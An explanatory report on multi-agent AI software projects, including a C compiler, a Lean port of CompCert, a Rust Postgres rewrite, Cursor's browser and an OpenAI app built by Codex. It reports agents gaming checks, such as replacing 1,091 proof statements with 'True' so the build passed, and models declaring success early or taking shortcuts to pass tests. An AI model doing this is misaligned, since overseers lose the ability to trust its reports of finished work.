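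In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, explains why writing a compiler suits AI agents. Compilers have clearly separated stages, and it is usually obvious whether the result works. A C compiler can also be checked against a published standard, large public test suites and several mature compilers, and few other programs of this size have so many checks already available.

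Compilers are still hard to get right. A faulty one can turn a correct program into a wrong one without warning, an error called a miscompilation.

### How the agents divided the work

Each agent worked in its own container on its own copy of the code. A short script started a new Claude Code session whenever the previous one ended. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions.

An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder and naming the file after the task, such as parsing "if" statements. The agents shared the project through Git, a system that tracks changes to code. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git blocked the second claim and that agent had to pick another task. After finishing a task, an agent merged in the changes other agents had made in the meantime, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. There were often conflicts between changes, but the agents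 could resolve them themselves.

No agent was in charge, and the agents could not message each other. Most took the next obvious problem. Carlini gave a few agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code, speeding up the compiler, writing documentation or criticising the design as an experienced Rust programmer would.

The agents generated 140 million tokens of output, or about 1,400 for each line of the finished compiler. A line of code is usually only about ten tokens long, so nearly all of the output was reasoning, commands, and code that the agents later replaced.

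### What Carlini supplied

Carlini asked for an optimising compiler, written from scratch, that was compatible with GCC (the standard open-source C compiler), could build Linux and could support several types of processor. He also made some design decisions, such as specifying an internal form in which each variable receives a value only once, which makes many optimisations easier. He left the details to the agents.

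He put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. He found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source projects, and added tests when he noticed the agents making a particular kind of mistake. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he set up continuous integration, which checks every change and rejects any that break working code.

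Carlini also worked around the model's limits. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, so he told the agents to keep detailed notes on the design and their progress. He kept the test output short so that it wouldn't fill the context window. Agents tended to spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, which let it spot regressions, but different agents got different samples. With 10% samples, sixteen agents would together cover about 81% of the tests.

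According to Anthropic's GitHub page for the project, *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, Claude wrote all of the code and all of the documentation except one paragraph. In that paragraph, a person explains that people wrote test cases but never debugged the code with Claude or commented on its quality. "Without human intervention" therefore fairly describes the coding but not the whole project.

### Sixteen agents and the same bug

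Dividing the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different open-source project to compile, such as the SQLite database or the Lua programming language.

This approach stopped working with the Linux kernel. Whether a kernel starts is a single pass-or-fail test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, which made them no better than one agent.

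Carlini solved this by using GCC as a trusted reference. Files compiled by different compilers can usually work together in one program, so his new test compiled most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler, CCC. If the kernel worked, CCC had compiled those files correctly. If it failed, CCC had miscompiled at least one of them, and the agent could recompile some of them with GCC to narrow down which.

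For example, suppose CCC wrongly compiles 20 of the 2,844 C files in a standard build of Linux 6.9. If CCC compiles every file, the kernel will still fail after an agent fixes one of the 20. But if each agent uses CCC for a random tenth of the files and GCC for the rest, it will have only about two bad files to find, and any two agents will usually have different ones. If only one of an agent's 284 CCC files is bad, the agent can find it in at most nine rounds by switching half of the remaining candidates to GCC each time.

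Some faults appeared only when CCC compiled both files in a particular pair. This could happen if the code it generated for each file used slightly too much memory, so that the kernel ran out of memory only when code in one file called code in the other. Carlini had to add a separate search for such pairs.

An agent could use GCC to find which file the new compiler got wrong, but it still had to work out why and fix the compiler. Even so, few new software projects have a trusted program that can replace any part of the unfinished one.

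### What the compiler could and couldn't do

Carlini reports that CCC built a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled SQLite, PostgreSQL, Redis, FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

GCC still had to compile the 16-bit code that runs early in Linux's startup on x86, because that code has to fit in 32 kilobytes and CCC's version took up more than 60. The agents had also started an assembler and a linker, but these still had bugs, so Carlini used GCC's tools for his demonstration. According to the GitHub page, a later version uses a built-in assembler and linker by default, and CCC has successfully built more than 150 additional projects, though the human-written paragraph warns that the documentation may contain false claims.

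Carlini tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining limitations, but fixes and new features kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of Opus 4.6's abilities.

Carlini had tried the same project with earlier Claude 4 models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 came out less than three months later. Carlini doesn't report scores for the earlier attempts or say whether they used the same tests and number of agents, so some of the improvement may have come from changes in his setup.

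Other people soon tested the compiler. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports that it compiled all 2,844 C files in an x86-64 kernel without an error, but linking the resulting files produced more than 40,000 errors. The test used GCC for the 16-bit stage and for files already written in assembly language, and CCC for the rest. Carlini had used GCC's assembler throughout his demonstration, which may explain why his build worked. One programmer reported on Hacker News that the RISC-V kernel built successfully but the x86-64 one didn't.

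The first complaint on the project's GitHub page was that CCC couldn't compile "hello world", the traditional first program, on new installations of two common versions of Linux. CCC was looking in the wrong place for some standard files.

Programs compiled with CCC also ran slowly. The table shows how long SQLite took on some database operations when built with each compiler, with GCC's optimisations turned off.

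| Operation | Built with GCC | Built with CCC | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert 100,000 rows | 0.065 s | 0.113 s | 1.7 times |
| Group and sort rows | 1.218 s | 8.39 s | 6.9 times |
| Match rows in two tables | 0.003 s | 1.06 s | 354 times |
| Find values missing from another table | 0.047 s | 7,432 s | 158,129 times |
| Whole benchmark of 42 operations | 10.3 s | 2 h 6 min | 737 times |

The database gave correct answers in every case. The overall figure is misleading, though, because a single operation took up about 98% of the CCC version's time. Without that operation, the CCC version would have been roughly ten times slower than GCC's.

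*CCC vs GCC* attributes the extreme case to CCC moving values in and out of memory instead of keeping them in the processor's fast storage. This slows each step, and the post argues that the delay adds up over a billion steps. But GCC's version couldn't have performed a billion steps in 0.047 seconds. It must have used a shortcut, such as looking up each value in an index, that CCC's version apparently didn't use. If so, CCC probably miscompiled part of SQLite in a way that affected its speed but not its answers.

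Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, is a better guide to typical speed. Eight standard benchmark programs performed more than 70% worse on average when compiled with CCC instead of GCC, so they took over three times as long to run.

### Testing with random programs

The tests that guided the agents can't show how well CCC handles other code. Differential testing, which runs two programs on the same input and compares their output, is one way to find out. For compilers, the input is a randomly generated C program. If that program prints a different number when compiled with CCC than with GCC, one of the compilers is probably wrong.

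John Regehr's research group developed two generators for this purpose, Csmith and YARPGen. YARPGen can also predict the correct output, so it doesn't need a second compiler. In an early test, CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen.

Regehr (2026) then tried to repair CCC. Whenever YARPGen exposed a miscompilation, he used another tool to cut the program down to a few lines, gave the result to GPT-5.3-Codex and asked for a fix. In one division bug, CCC sometimes read a positive 32-bit number in a format that reserves half its range for negative numbers. This turned 3,357,492,005 into −937,475,291, so dividing it by three gave a negative answer.

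After 11 fixes, Regehr ran about 200,000 programs from each generator overnight and found no more miscompilations. The remaining failure rate on each generator's programs is therefore probably below one in 60,000. Both generators use only part of the C language, so CCC almost certainly has other bugs.

Human-written compilers have bugs of this kind too. Yang, Chen and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). But Regehr notes that most of the bugs in mature compilers are in their complex optimisations, while CCC made basic mistakes about the rules of C. He found CCC impressive "at some level" but thought it wasn't even a useful prototype for people who work on production compilers.

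Random testing also missed CCC's failures to reject invalid programs, because the generators produce only valid ones. A C compiler should reject a program that tries to do arithmetic on a whole record, for example. Derek Jones, who has written commercial compilers, found that CCC failed to catch many such errors. In Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), he suggests this is because the model learned mainly from code that compiles. Carlini's tests are at least as likely a cause, because Linux and SQLite contain valid C and agents could get them to build without writing these checks.

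Comparing AI-written code with a trusted program has since become a common way to check it, but this catches errors only when the chosen inputs reveal them. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) examined 11 systems that translate C programs into Rust. All 11 had released faulty translations, including 86 that had passed the systems' own checks. One system, VERT, had 90 recorded passes from a verification tool, but the tool had not reached the statement it was supposed to check in any of them.

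### Lattner's review

Lattner read CCC's code and its history and called the project a milestone. The first major commit (a saved set of changes) already contained the basic structure of a compiler, and the agents kept the parts working together as the project grew. He compared the result to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project.

Lattner saw nothing new in the design, which closely follows LLVM and uses some of the same names for its internal operations. He also thought that several choices were meant to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem, and he expected CCC to do poorly on code outside its test suite.

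Regehr's results partly support this. An error rate of 14% on Csmith's programs is terrible for a compiler, but 11 small fixes were enough to remove the errors. They wouldn't have been enough if the agents had built the whole design around the tests, so the basic structure was evidently more general than some of the code in it.

Jones also found that one of CCC's optimisations, which is supposed to avoid calculating the same value twice, had no effect in the few programs he tried. Tests that check only a program's output can't detect this, because the output is the same either way.

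### Did the agents copy existing compilers?

Carlini called CCC a "clean-room" implementation because the agents had no internet access. In copyright disputes, the term usually means the programmers never saw the original code. Many commenters on Hacker News objected that Claude had learned from public code, including existing C compilers. Lattner agrees that GCC's and LLVM's code was in the training data, and thinks Claude in effect translated large parts of it into Rust. He also notes that others found files in CCC that closely resembled existing ones.

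Jones searched for some of CCC's comments and found no matches elsewhere. This makes word-for-word copying less likely, but it can't rule out that Claude reworded material from its training data. The overlap measurements in E2E-SWE have the same limitation.

Defenders of the project replied that only GCC and LLVM's Clang could compile Linux, and neither is written in Rust. A stronger reply is that earlier Opus models had presumably learned from much of the same code, yet couldn't build a compiler that handled large projects. Familiarity with compilers probably helped a great deal, but the agents also had to keep a large codebase working for two weeks.

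The other main objection was that people had already done much of the hard work by writing GCC and the test suites. One commenter had spent nearly a decade at Google getting Clang to build Linux, and another replied that such work had produced the tests the agents relied on. This is a good reason not to compare two weeks of agent time with GCC's decades of development. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a further reason from the software executive Steve Sinofsky, which is that GCC already worked for the C of its day in 1987 and its developers spent the following decades adapting it to new languages, processors and optimisations.

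The project is therefore good evidence that agents in early 2026 could build a large program of a familiar kind when they had excellent tests. It is much weaker evidence that they could build new kinds of software, for which someone would first have to decide what counts as correct.

### Long builds in late 2026

Carlini describes only one finished compiler from Opus 4.6, so readers can't tell how much luck was involved. FrontierSWE, a benchmark of very long programming tasks, reduces this problem by running each task more than once. Prime Intellect, a company that helped create one of the tasks, says that agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task on the first version and failed almost all of the tasks.

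Version 2 came out in September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, it has 34 tasks with a limit of 20 hours each, and each model attempts every task five times. The tasks include rebuilding Git in the programming language Zig, training a weather-forecasting model, and decoding speech from recordings of brain activity. The headline score averages all runs on a scale from 0 to 100%, so it gives partial credit and isn't comparable with the number of tasks solved in the first version. It also combines programming with scientific research, so the separate score for implementation tasks is a better measure of the ability to build software.

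Newer agents have also built other C compilers. In *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026), agents started from a nearly empty project and tested their compiler against Clang on 100 programs generated by Csmith. A series of repairs fixed 32 failing programs without breaking any of the 61 that already worked. Opus 4.6 had struggled to avoid such regressions, although 100 programs is a small test compared with compiling the Linux kernel.

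CompCert is a C compiler with a mathematical proof that compiled programs behave as their source code specifies. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used parallel agents to translate its code and proofs from Rocq to Lean, two similar systems for writing proofs that a computer can check. One expert directed the agents, and the work took about six weeks.

The team planned how to divide the work much more carefully than Carlini had. They split the compiler into 166 parts and had agents translate the definitions and the statements to be proved before most of the proofs. This let agents work on different proofs at the same time without changing definitions that others relied on.

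The first review found that agents had replaced 1,091 of the statements with "True". Lean always accepts a proof of "True", so the project still built without errors, even though proving those statements would have shown nothing about the compiler. The statements were corrected through repeated reviews against the original before the main proof work began, and the agents eventually completed all 4,908 required proofs.

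The expert sent the agents 1,071 messages or other instructions. Nearly 89% were about organising the work, and only three gave technical direction. CompCert4Lean is a translation of an existing compiler, not new software built from scratch, so the agents had the complete original design to follow.

### Rebuilding Postgres in Rust

Postgres is a widely used database with about a million lines of C code. In April 2026, Michael Malis, a programmer with years of experience running it, began using agents to rebuild it in Rust. He describes the first two weeks in *pgrust*. He had OpenAI's Codex read the Postgres source code and explain how each part worked, then worked with Codex to write a simpler version. After two weeks, the new version, pgrust, had 250,000 lines and passed a third of Postgres's own regression tests, which consist of about 50,000 queries.

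Malis first had several agents build whole features in parallel. They wrote tens of thousands of lines in two to three hours, but he then spent another two hours merging the results, because even unrelated features changed the same central parts of the database. He switched to small tasks, with agents merging their code as soon as it passed some tests. This let him run up to 17 agents, the most his computer could handle.

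He also found that a feature's size was a poor guide to its difficulty. Codex took longer to add comments on tables than to add most of the support for JSON, a common data format. JSON support was mostly new code, while comments required changes to existing code.

Feng reports in *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* that the first version passed 96% of the tests in early May, but Malis abandoned it in June for a new approach. A conventional tool, c2rust, translated the original C code into Rust line by line, and Claude then rewrote and checked the result in about a thousand pieces.

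| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Agents wrote new code after studying Postgres | A tool translated the C code and agents rewrote the result |
| Main AI system | OpenAI's Codex | Claude Fable 5 |
| Time | About two months | 13 days |
| Best result on the regression tests | 96% | 100% of 46,066 queries |

Feng, who runs a company that sells Postgres software, concludes that a "clean-room" rewrite failed and a translation succeeded. But the first version wasn't a clean-room project, since Codex had read the source code. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the second version used a newer model and Malis had learned from the first. Translation does have an advantage for the last few percent of the tests, because it carries over thousands of small decisions that an agent writing new code would have to discover one by one.

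Passing all the tests doesn't make pgrust a safe replacement for Postgres. Feng points out that the public test script runs the queries one after another and turns off the feature that forces data onto the disk. It therefore doesn't test whether the database can handle many users at once or keep their data after a power failure. Malis had already found a bug of this kind in the first version, which failed to write some changes to the disk. According to the project's GitHub page, *pgrust* by malisper, it isn't ready for production use.

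The testing also found bugs in Postgres itself. Dan Luu, in *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*, lists several, including errors in handling sums of money and wrong results from searches of JSON data. Luu sees them as a sign that Malis tested thoroughly. He adds that most AI-written rewrites are poor and that he would have dismissed pgrust too if he hadn't known Malis.

Luu has watched the models improve on smaller builds. For one task, agents had to write their own version of the compression tool zstd. GPT-6 Astra passed every test in more than 99% of attempts, at about $1 per attempt, so he had to find harder tasks. He still finds that not everything "just works". Newer models let him attempt more ambitious projects, but their ability to check their own work has improved more slowly than their ability to write code.

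## A web browser written by Cursor's agents

A few weeks before Carlini described his compiler, Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, published an experiment with far more agents. Its engineer Wilson Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. The agents ran mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The browser, called FastRender, could display real web pages, but the published code didn't compile when outsiders first tried it.

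A browser engine turns the text of a web page into a picture. It parses the HTML into a tree of elements, works out which style rules apply to each one, calculates where everything goes and draws the result. A JavaScript engine runs the page's programs, which can change the tree at any moment and make the browser repeat the later steps. In an interview with the programmer Simon Willison, Lin said he chose a browser because it is ambitious but well specified, and because anyone can see how well it works (Willison, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026).

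### From one agent to a tree of planners

The project began in November 2025 as Lin's personal experiment. His longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the designs he tried. He first asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan and told it to "keep going" whenever it stopped. It lost track of the work and announced success long before it was done. He then had an agent work out how the parts of the project depended on each other, and manually started agents on those that could be built in parallel. The work went faster, but the results were hardly better, because the agents couldn't communicate.

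Cursor's first multi-agent system gave every agent the same role. Each one checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock kept two agents from changing the file at once, but agents held it for too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents got about as much done as one to three. Removing the lock cut the waiting. It didn't fix a deeper problem, which was that no agent took responsibility for the whole browser, so they all made small, safe changes and left the hard parts alone. (Carlini's 16 agents managed with a similar arrangement, but each of their claims was a separate file.)

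Lin then separated planning from execution. A planner set out the work, an executor handed tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each round whether to run another. This solved many of the coordination problems, but a round lasted as long as its slowest worker and the plan couldn't change partway through. Lin next merged the planner and executor into one agent that planned continuously, but it had too many jobs. It paused at random, wrote code itself instead of delegating, and declared the project complete too early.

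In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can give an area such as page styling to a subplanner, which can divide the area again. Each worker does one task on its own copy of the code, without talking to other workers, and reports to the planner that requested the task. The report includes doubts and unexpected findings, so the planner can respond with new tasks. During Willison's interview, the control screen for one machine working on styling showed nine planners and 111 tasks in progress after 46 hours. One planner was responsible for the speed of matching style rules to elements, and one worker was fixing a fault in how the code handled namespaces.

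Lin eventually removed the judge, because agents were reasonably good at following instructions to completion. He also removed an "integrator" that checked and merged all changes, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it. At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once, roughly 300 on each large machine.

### What kept the agents on course

Once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it, so the agents depended on automatic feedback. Their workspace contained the official web standards, the Rust compiler caught many mistakes, and in the early stages agents compared screenshots of their pages with a correct image.

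Lin at first required the code to compile after every change, but one typo could then halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and overwrote each other's work. He decided to let small errors through and rely on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. He reports that the number of errors stayed low and steady, though the code was rarely free of them. Carlini instead rejected any change that broke working code, but he had far fewer agents that could be held up.

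People influenced the browser mostly by rewriting the instructions between runs. When the instructions emphasised implementing the standards, agents spent their time on features that few pages use. They paid little attention to speed until Lin added explicit requirements and time limits. An early version, planned without JavaScript, had a structure that could never have grown into a full browser, which Lin blames on his own specification.

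Lin preferred GPT-5.2 for long runs because it stayed focused and followed instructions precisely, while Opus 4.5 tended to stop early, take shortcuts and hand control back to the user. He also found GPT-5.2 a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, a model trained specifically for coding. Many of the agents' instructions were about how to work within the system without a user, and the general models were better at that. Lin gives no measurements for any of this. How much stopping early matters also depends partly on the scaffold, since Carlini's script started a new session whenever Opus 4.6 ended one.

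### What the browser displayed

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Willison describes compiling FastRender on his Mac on 19 January, after Cursor had repaired the code and added build instructions. Google's home page looked mostly right, but the buttons had the wrong style and one had a huge plus sign beside it. His own blog was legible, but a decorative quotation mark that should have appeared once was repeated. A few days later, Lin showed him GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN in FastRender, and the pages were usable but slow to appear.

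JavaScript didn't work in that demonstration because the agents were still writing the JavaScript engine and had switched it off. So FastRender could show pages that arrive as finished text and styles, but it couldn't run web applications such as online email or maps.

### The code that didn't compile

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced the browser more boldly than Lin had, writing "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor" in a post quoted by Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. He said it had more than three million lines of code, a rendering engine written from scratch and a custom JavaScript engine.

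Two days after Lin's post, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly and that the project's automatic checks were failing. Cursor had not supplied a working version that people could use to check its screenshots. The programmer concluded that the browser had seemingly never compiled.

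That last inference goes too far. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits an hour, so 100 commits could take as little as six minutes. A system that tolerates small errors can easily go that long without a clean version. But the basic complaint was fair, because if a company announces that it has built a browser, other people should be able to start it.

Lin replied on Hacker News that the experimental system sometimes left the code incomplete, as it had when the post came out, and that he had since merged a newer snapshot that fixed the build. Another commenter asked what he had done to repair it and who had made certain commits. Repairs made by people would weaken the claim that the agents reached working code by themselves. Lin later said that agents made the "vast majority" of the commits, and recommended keeping a separate, working branch where an agent regularly cleans up a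 snapshot before release. Cursor could have avoided most of the dispute by publishing a branch like that.

### What "from scratch" could mean

Critics also concluded from the list of outside libraries that the agents had merely assembled existing parts, mainly from Servo, an open-source browser engine that began at Mozilla. A commenter who looked at how FastRender used those parts described more limited reuse. Servo code split the HTML into its basic pieces, matched style rules to elements and supplied some low-level structures. Another library, Taffy, handled flexbox and grid, two modern ways of arranging a page.

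Lin said the agents were developing the rest themselves, including the JavaScript engine, the element tree, the older layout methods and the code that paints the page. The visible glitches lend his account some support because, as Willison pointed out, a program that merely wrapped an existing engine wouldn't have made such obvious mistakes.

The agents chose nearly all of FastRender's libraries, and Lin hadn't told them which ones they could use. One agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, because it needed a working engine and the agents writing FastRender's own hadn't finished. It noted that the project should replace QuickJS later.

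Lin suggested that a browser could still count as "from scratch" if it used only libraries that other major browsers also use. That is reasonable, since nobody expects a new browser to include its own encryption or image decoding. Skia, which draws graphics, and HarfBuzz, which arranges letters, would meet this standard, but Taffy and QuickJS would not. Lin agreed that the agents should have written some of the borrowed parts themselves. By his own standard, the January browser wasn't built from scratch, though much of its engine was new. He listed the forbidden libraries in the instructions for a later run, and reports that this fixed the problem.

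Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the Servo browser engine, called FastRender's code "a tangle of spaghetti" and its design "uniquely bad", Buntz reports in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (2026). Terzian thought agents could help build a browser engine if human experts set or approved the patterns the agents followed.

### One person, one agent and 20,000 lines

Later in January, embedding-shape built a rival browser in three days with a single agent. According to a discussion of embedding-shape's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, the agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.2, and it worked from a file of project requirements and a file of general instructions that embedding-shape keeps for most projects.

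The resulting browser was 20,000 lines of Rust and used no outside Rust libraries, although it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. In a post also titled *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) reported that when he opened his blog in the browser, everything was in the right place apart from one missing image. He had assumed such a project would need a sophisticated multi-agent system and millions of lines of code.

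By Willison's count, FastRender had roughly 1.6 million lines of code, about 80 times as many as the small browser. But FastRender's agents were attempting a much larger share of the web standards, including JavaScript, and they ran unsupervised, while an experienced programmer directed the small browser's agent for three days. Nobody has published results for both browsers on the same set of pages. The small browser shows that displaying a page like Willison's takes only a tiny fraction of FastRender's code, so FastRender's length isn't evidence of how hard that part was.

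### Why lines of code mislead

The size of FastRender is uncertain. Lin's post gave over a million lines of code, Cursor's chief operating officer later said 1.3 million, and Truell said more than three million. Buntz found 3.16 million lines of Rust in the whole repository, but that count included other people's libraries, test material and the agents' scratch files.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) estimated that an average team would need about 110 person-years to write that much Rust. The estimate is based on the amount of code, so unnecessary code makes the achievement look bigger. If it covers all 3.16 million lines, the rate is nearly 29,000 lines per person per year. At that rate, the small browser would take one person about eight months.

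The same analysis gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it in the bottom 5% of the systems the company sees. Changing it would take about four times as long as changing a codebase that scored 4. The company sells the tool that produced these scores and didn't test how well the browser displays pages, but its findings match Terzian's reading of the code. The company also cites an estimate that the experiment used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices, compared with less than $20,000 for Carlini's compiler.

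Lin later produced the clearest evidence against counting lines of code. By July 2026, he had redesigned the system, and he wrote that the browser "fell far short of polished software". *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares how the old and new systems rebuilt the SQLite database in Rust from its 835 pages of documentation. The agents didn't know about the tests that would be used to grade their work. In the runs below, a strong model planned the work and Composer 2.5, a cheaper model, carried it out.

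| Planner | Old system: lines of code | Old system: tests passed | New system: lines of code | New system: tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64,305 | 100% | 9,908 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19,013 | 97% | 4,645 | 100% |

With Fable 5 as the planner, the old system needed more than six times as much code as the new one to pass the same tests. Some of the difference could come from the new system leaving out things the tests don't check, although Lin's team also reviewed the runs for shortcuts and uneven work.

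The number of commits was no better as a measure. When Grok 4.5 did both jobs, the old system made 68,000 commits in under two hours, about 70 times the new system's pace. But it ran into more than 70,000 conflicts between changes, and Lin had to pause it. Planners without information about each other had built the same parts more than once, including three separate packages for SQL, the language used to query the database. The new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours and later passed every test.

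## An OpenAI product with no hand-written code

Carlini's compiler and Cursor's browser were experiments that nobody relied on for daily work. Over the same months, OpenAI was using its coding agent, Codex, to build an application for its own staff. In late August 2025, a small team started with an empty repository (the shared store of a project's files and their history) and a rule that no person could write any of the code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), written by the project leader, describes the next five months.

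| Measure | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|
| Team | Three engineers at first, later seven |
| Code | About a million lines, including internal tools and documentation |
| Merged changes | About 1,500 |
| Users | Hundreds inside OpenAI, some of them daily, plus outside testers |
| Time needed | About a tenth of the time to write it by hand (OpenAI's own estimate) |

Each merged change added nearly 700 lines on average. Engineers averaged 3.5 changes a day, so each was responsible for more than 2,000 new lines a day, far more than a person can review carefully.

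### What the engineers did instead of typing

Lopopolo says in *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a Latent Space podcast interview, that for the first month and a half he worked ten times slower than he would have by hand. The early models often couldn't put a whole feature together. When Codex failed, the engineers broke the feature into smaller pieces and asked what tool or information the agent was missing. They then had Codex build the missing part and tried again.

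Much of that missing information was in chat threads and people's heads, where Codex couldn't access it. The team first put its instructions into one big file, but this took up space in the context window and soon went out of date. The team then switched to a file of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents for design documents, plans and product specifications elsewhere in the repository. These documents also describe the customers and the team's goals for the next year. Automatic checks look for broken links and outdated pages, and an agent regularly compares the documentation with the code.

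The engineers also set strict rules for the structure of the code. Each area of the product has six layers, from basic data definitions to the screens that users see, and code can depend on other layers in only one direction. For example, the code that fetches data can't depend on the code that draws a button. A linter, a program that checks code against rules, rejects any violation, and its error message includes instructions for Codex to fix it. Within these limits, Codex could write the code in any way. Lopopolo says companies usually put off this kind of structure until they have hundreds of engineers. His team of seven ended up with about 500 separate packages, because each engineer was directing many agents whose work would otherwise have conflicted.

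Testing by hand became the next bottleneck, so the team let Codex start a separate copy of the application for each change. Codex could click through the copy, take screenshots and search its logs. An engineer could then ask for the application to start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex could measure the startup time, change the code and measure again. A single run sometimes lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

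People still set priorities, turned users' feedback into requirements and judged the results. They also tried to turn each correction into a lasting rule. For example, when the team got an alert because part of the program had no timeout (a limit on how long it waits for a reply), Lopopolo asked Codex in one message to add one and to update the documentation to require timeouts on all network calls.

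### From request to merge

Suppose users ask for a way to export a report as a spreadsheet. With the process that Lopopolo describes in the post and the interview, the work would be divided like this:

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Decide to build the feature and specify what the exported file must contain | Engineer |
| Read the documentation, then write the code and its tests | Codex |
| Start the application, export a report and record a video of it working | Codex |
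| Review the proposed change | Other Codex agents, and a person if one chooses to |
| Answer the reviewers, fix any failed checks and merge the change | Codex |
| Read a sample of the merged code | Engineer |
| Try out the new version and approve its release | A person |

Codex writes the feature and the tests, and other Codex agents review both. If the engineer's request is ambiguous, the agents could all misread it in the same way. The main protections are a clear request and a person trying the application at the end. That check is quick, so it could easily miss a fault in a rarely used feature.

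At first, the agent that wrote the code tried to satisfy every comment from the reviewing agents, so some changes went back and forth without being finished. The team then told the reviewers to favour merging and leave out minor problems, and allowed the coding agent to disagree with suggestions or postpone them.

By February 2026, Codex could take some changes from a single prompt to a merge, asking a person only when it needed a judgement. Lopopolo cautions that this depends heavily on this repository's tools and structure, and that other teams shouldn't expect it without a similar investment. His team later built a system called Symphony, which hands tasks to agents without an engineer watching each one. If a person rejects the result, Symphony deletes the work and starts again, though the engineer is supposed to work out first what the agent was missing.

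Some work still needed close human attention, especially the most open-ended part of building new software. In the Latent Space interview, Lopopolo says that models couldn't yet turn a new product idea into a prototype in one attempt. He spent much of his time guiding Codex through new designs, where the application had no existing screens to copy, and through the hardest reorganisations of the code.

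### Fridays spent on "AI slop"

Codex copied patterns that were already in the repository, including bad ones. If the code in one file relies on a guess about the format of incoming data instead of checking it, Codex may do the same in later files. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they couldn't keep up as Codex produced more code.

The team then wrote a set of "golden principles", such as using a shared function instead of writing another version of it. Background agents regularly scan the code for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. This lets the team remove bad patterns daily, before they spread. But someone has to notice and describe a bad pattern before the agents can look for it, and bad patterns are harder to notice when people read only a sample of the code.

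The engineers also lost track of their product. Lopopolo says he often didn't know what state the code was in. Once, a colleague had an agent replace the tool that Codex used to operate the application, and Lopopolo didn't know it had happened. The team now meets for 45 minutes every day, mainly to keep everyone informed.

At the end of December, each engineer was merging about 3.5 changes a day. In January, with GPT-5.2 and no other changes to the repository, the rate rose to between five and ten. However, GPT-5.3 was less likely to wait for slow commands, so the team spent a week reworking the build process until it took less than a minute.

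### How much the account can establish

OpenAI sells Codex, and Lopopolo's team develops products that help businesses use agents, so the company benefits if the project looks successful. The code is private, and the post gives no figures for bugs, outages or user satisfaction.

The claimed time saving is the least well supported figure. Nobody built the same product by hand for comparison, and it isn't clear whether "1/10th the time" refers to calendar months or hours of work. If it means calendar months, a team of the same size would have needed more than four years to build the product by hand. But people probably wouldn't have written the same million lines, so the amount of code can exaggerate the achievement, as it can with Cursor's browser. Some of the code exists only to help agents, and Codex sometimes rewrote parts of public libraries because the originals were hard for it to inspect.

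The estimate also leaves out the cost of computing. Latent Space estimates that the team uses about a billion tokens a day, and that this would cost an outside customer $2,000 to $3,000 a day. A company paying several experienced engineers can afford that, but it isn't a trivial expense for a small business.

The account is better evidence that the approach can work at all. A company is unlikely to invent hundreds of users among its own employees, and Lopopolo is open about the slow start and the weekly clean-ups. He says the team doesn't know how well the structure will hold up over years. He also stresses that the project started from an empty repository, so the results may not apply to older code. The product is a desktop application, and a person approves each release, so a bad merge doesn't immediately reach users. A payment system or hospital database would need much stronger checks.

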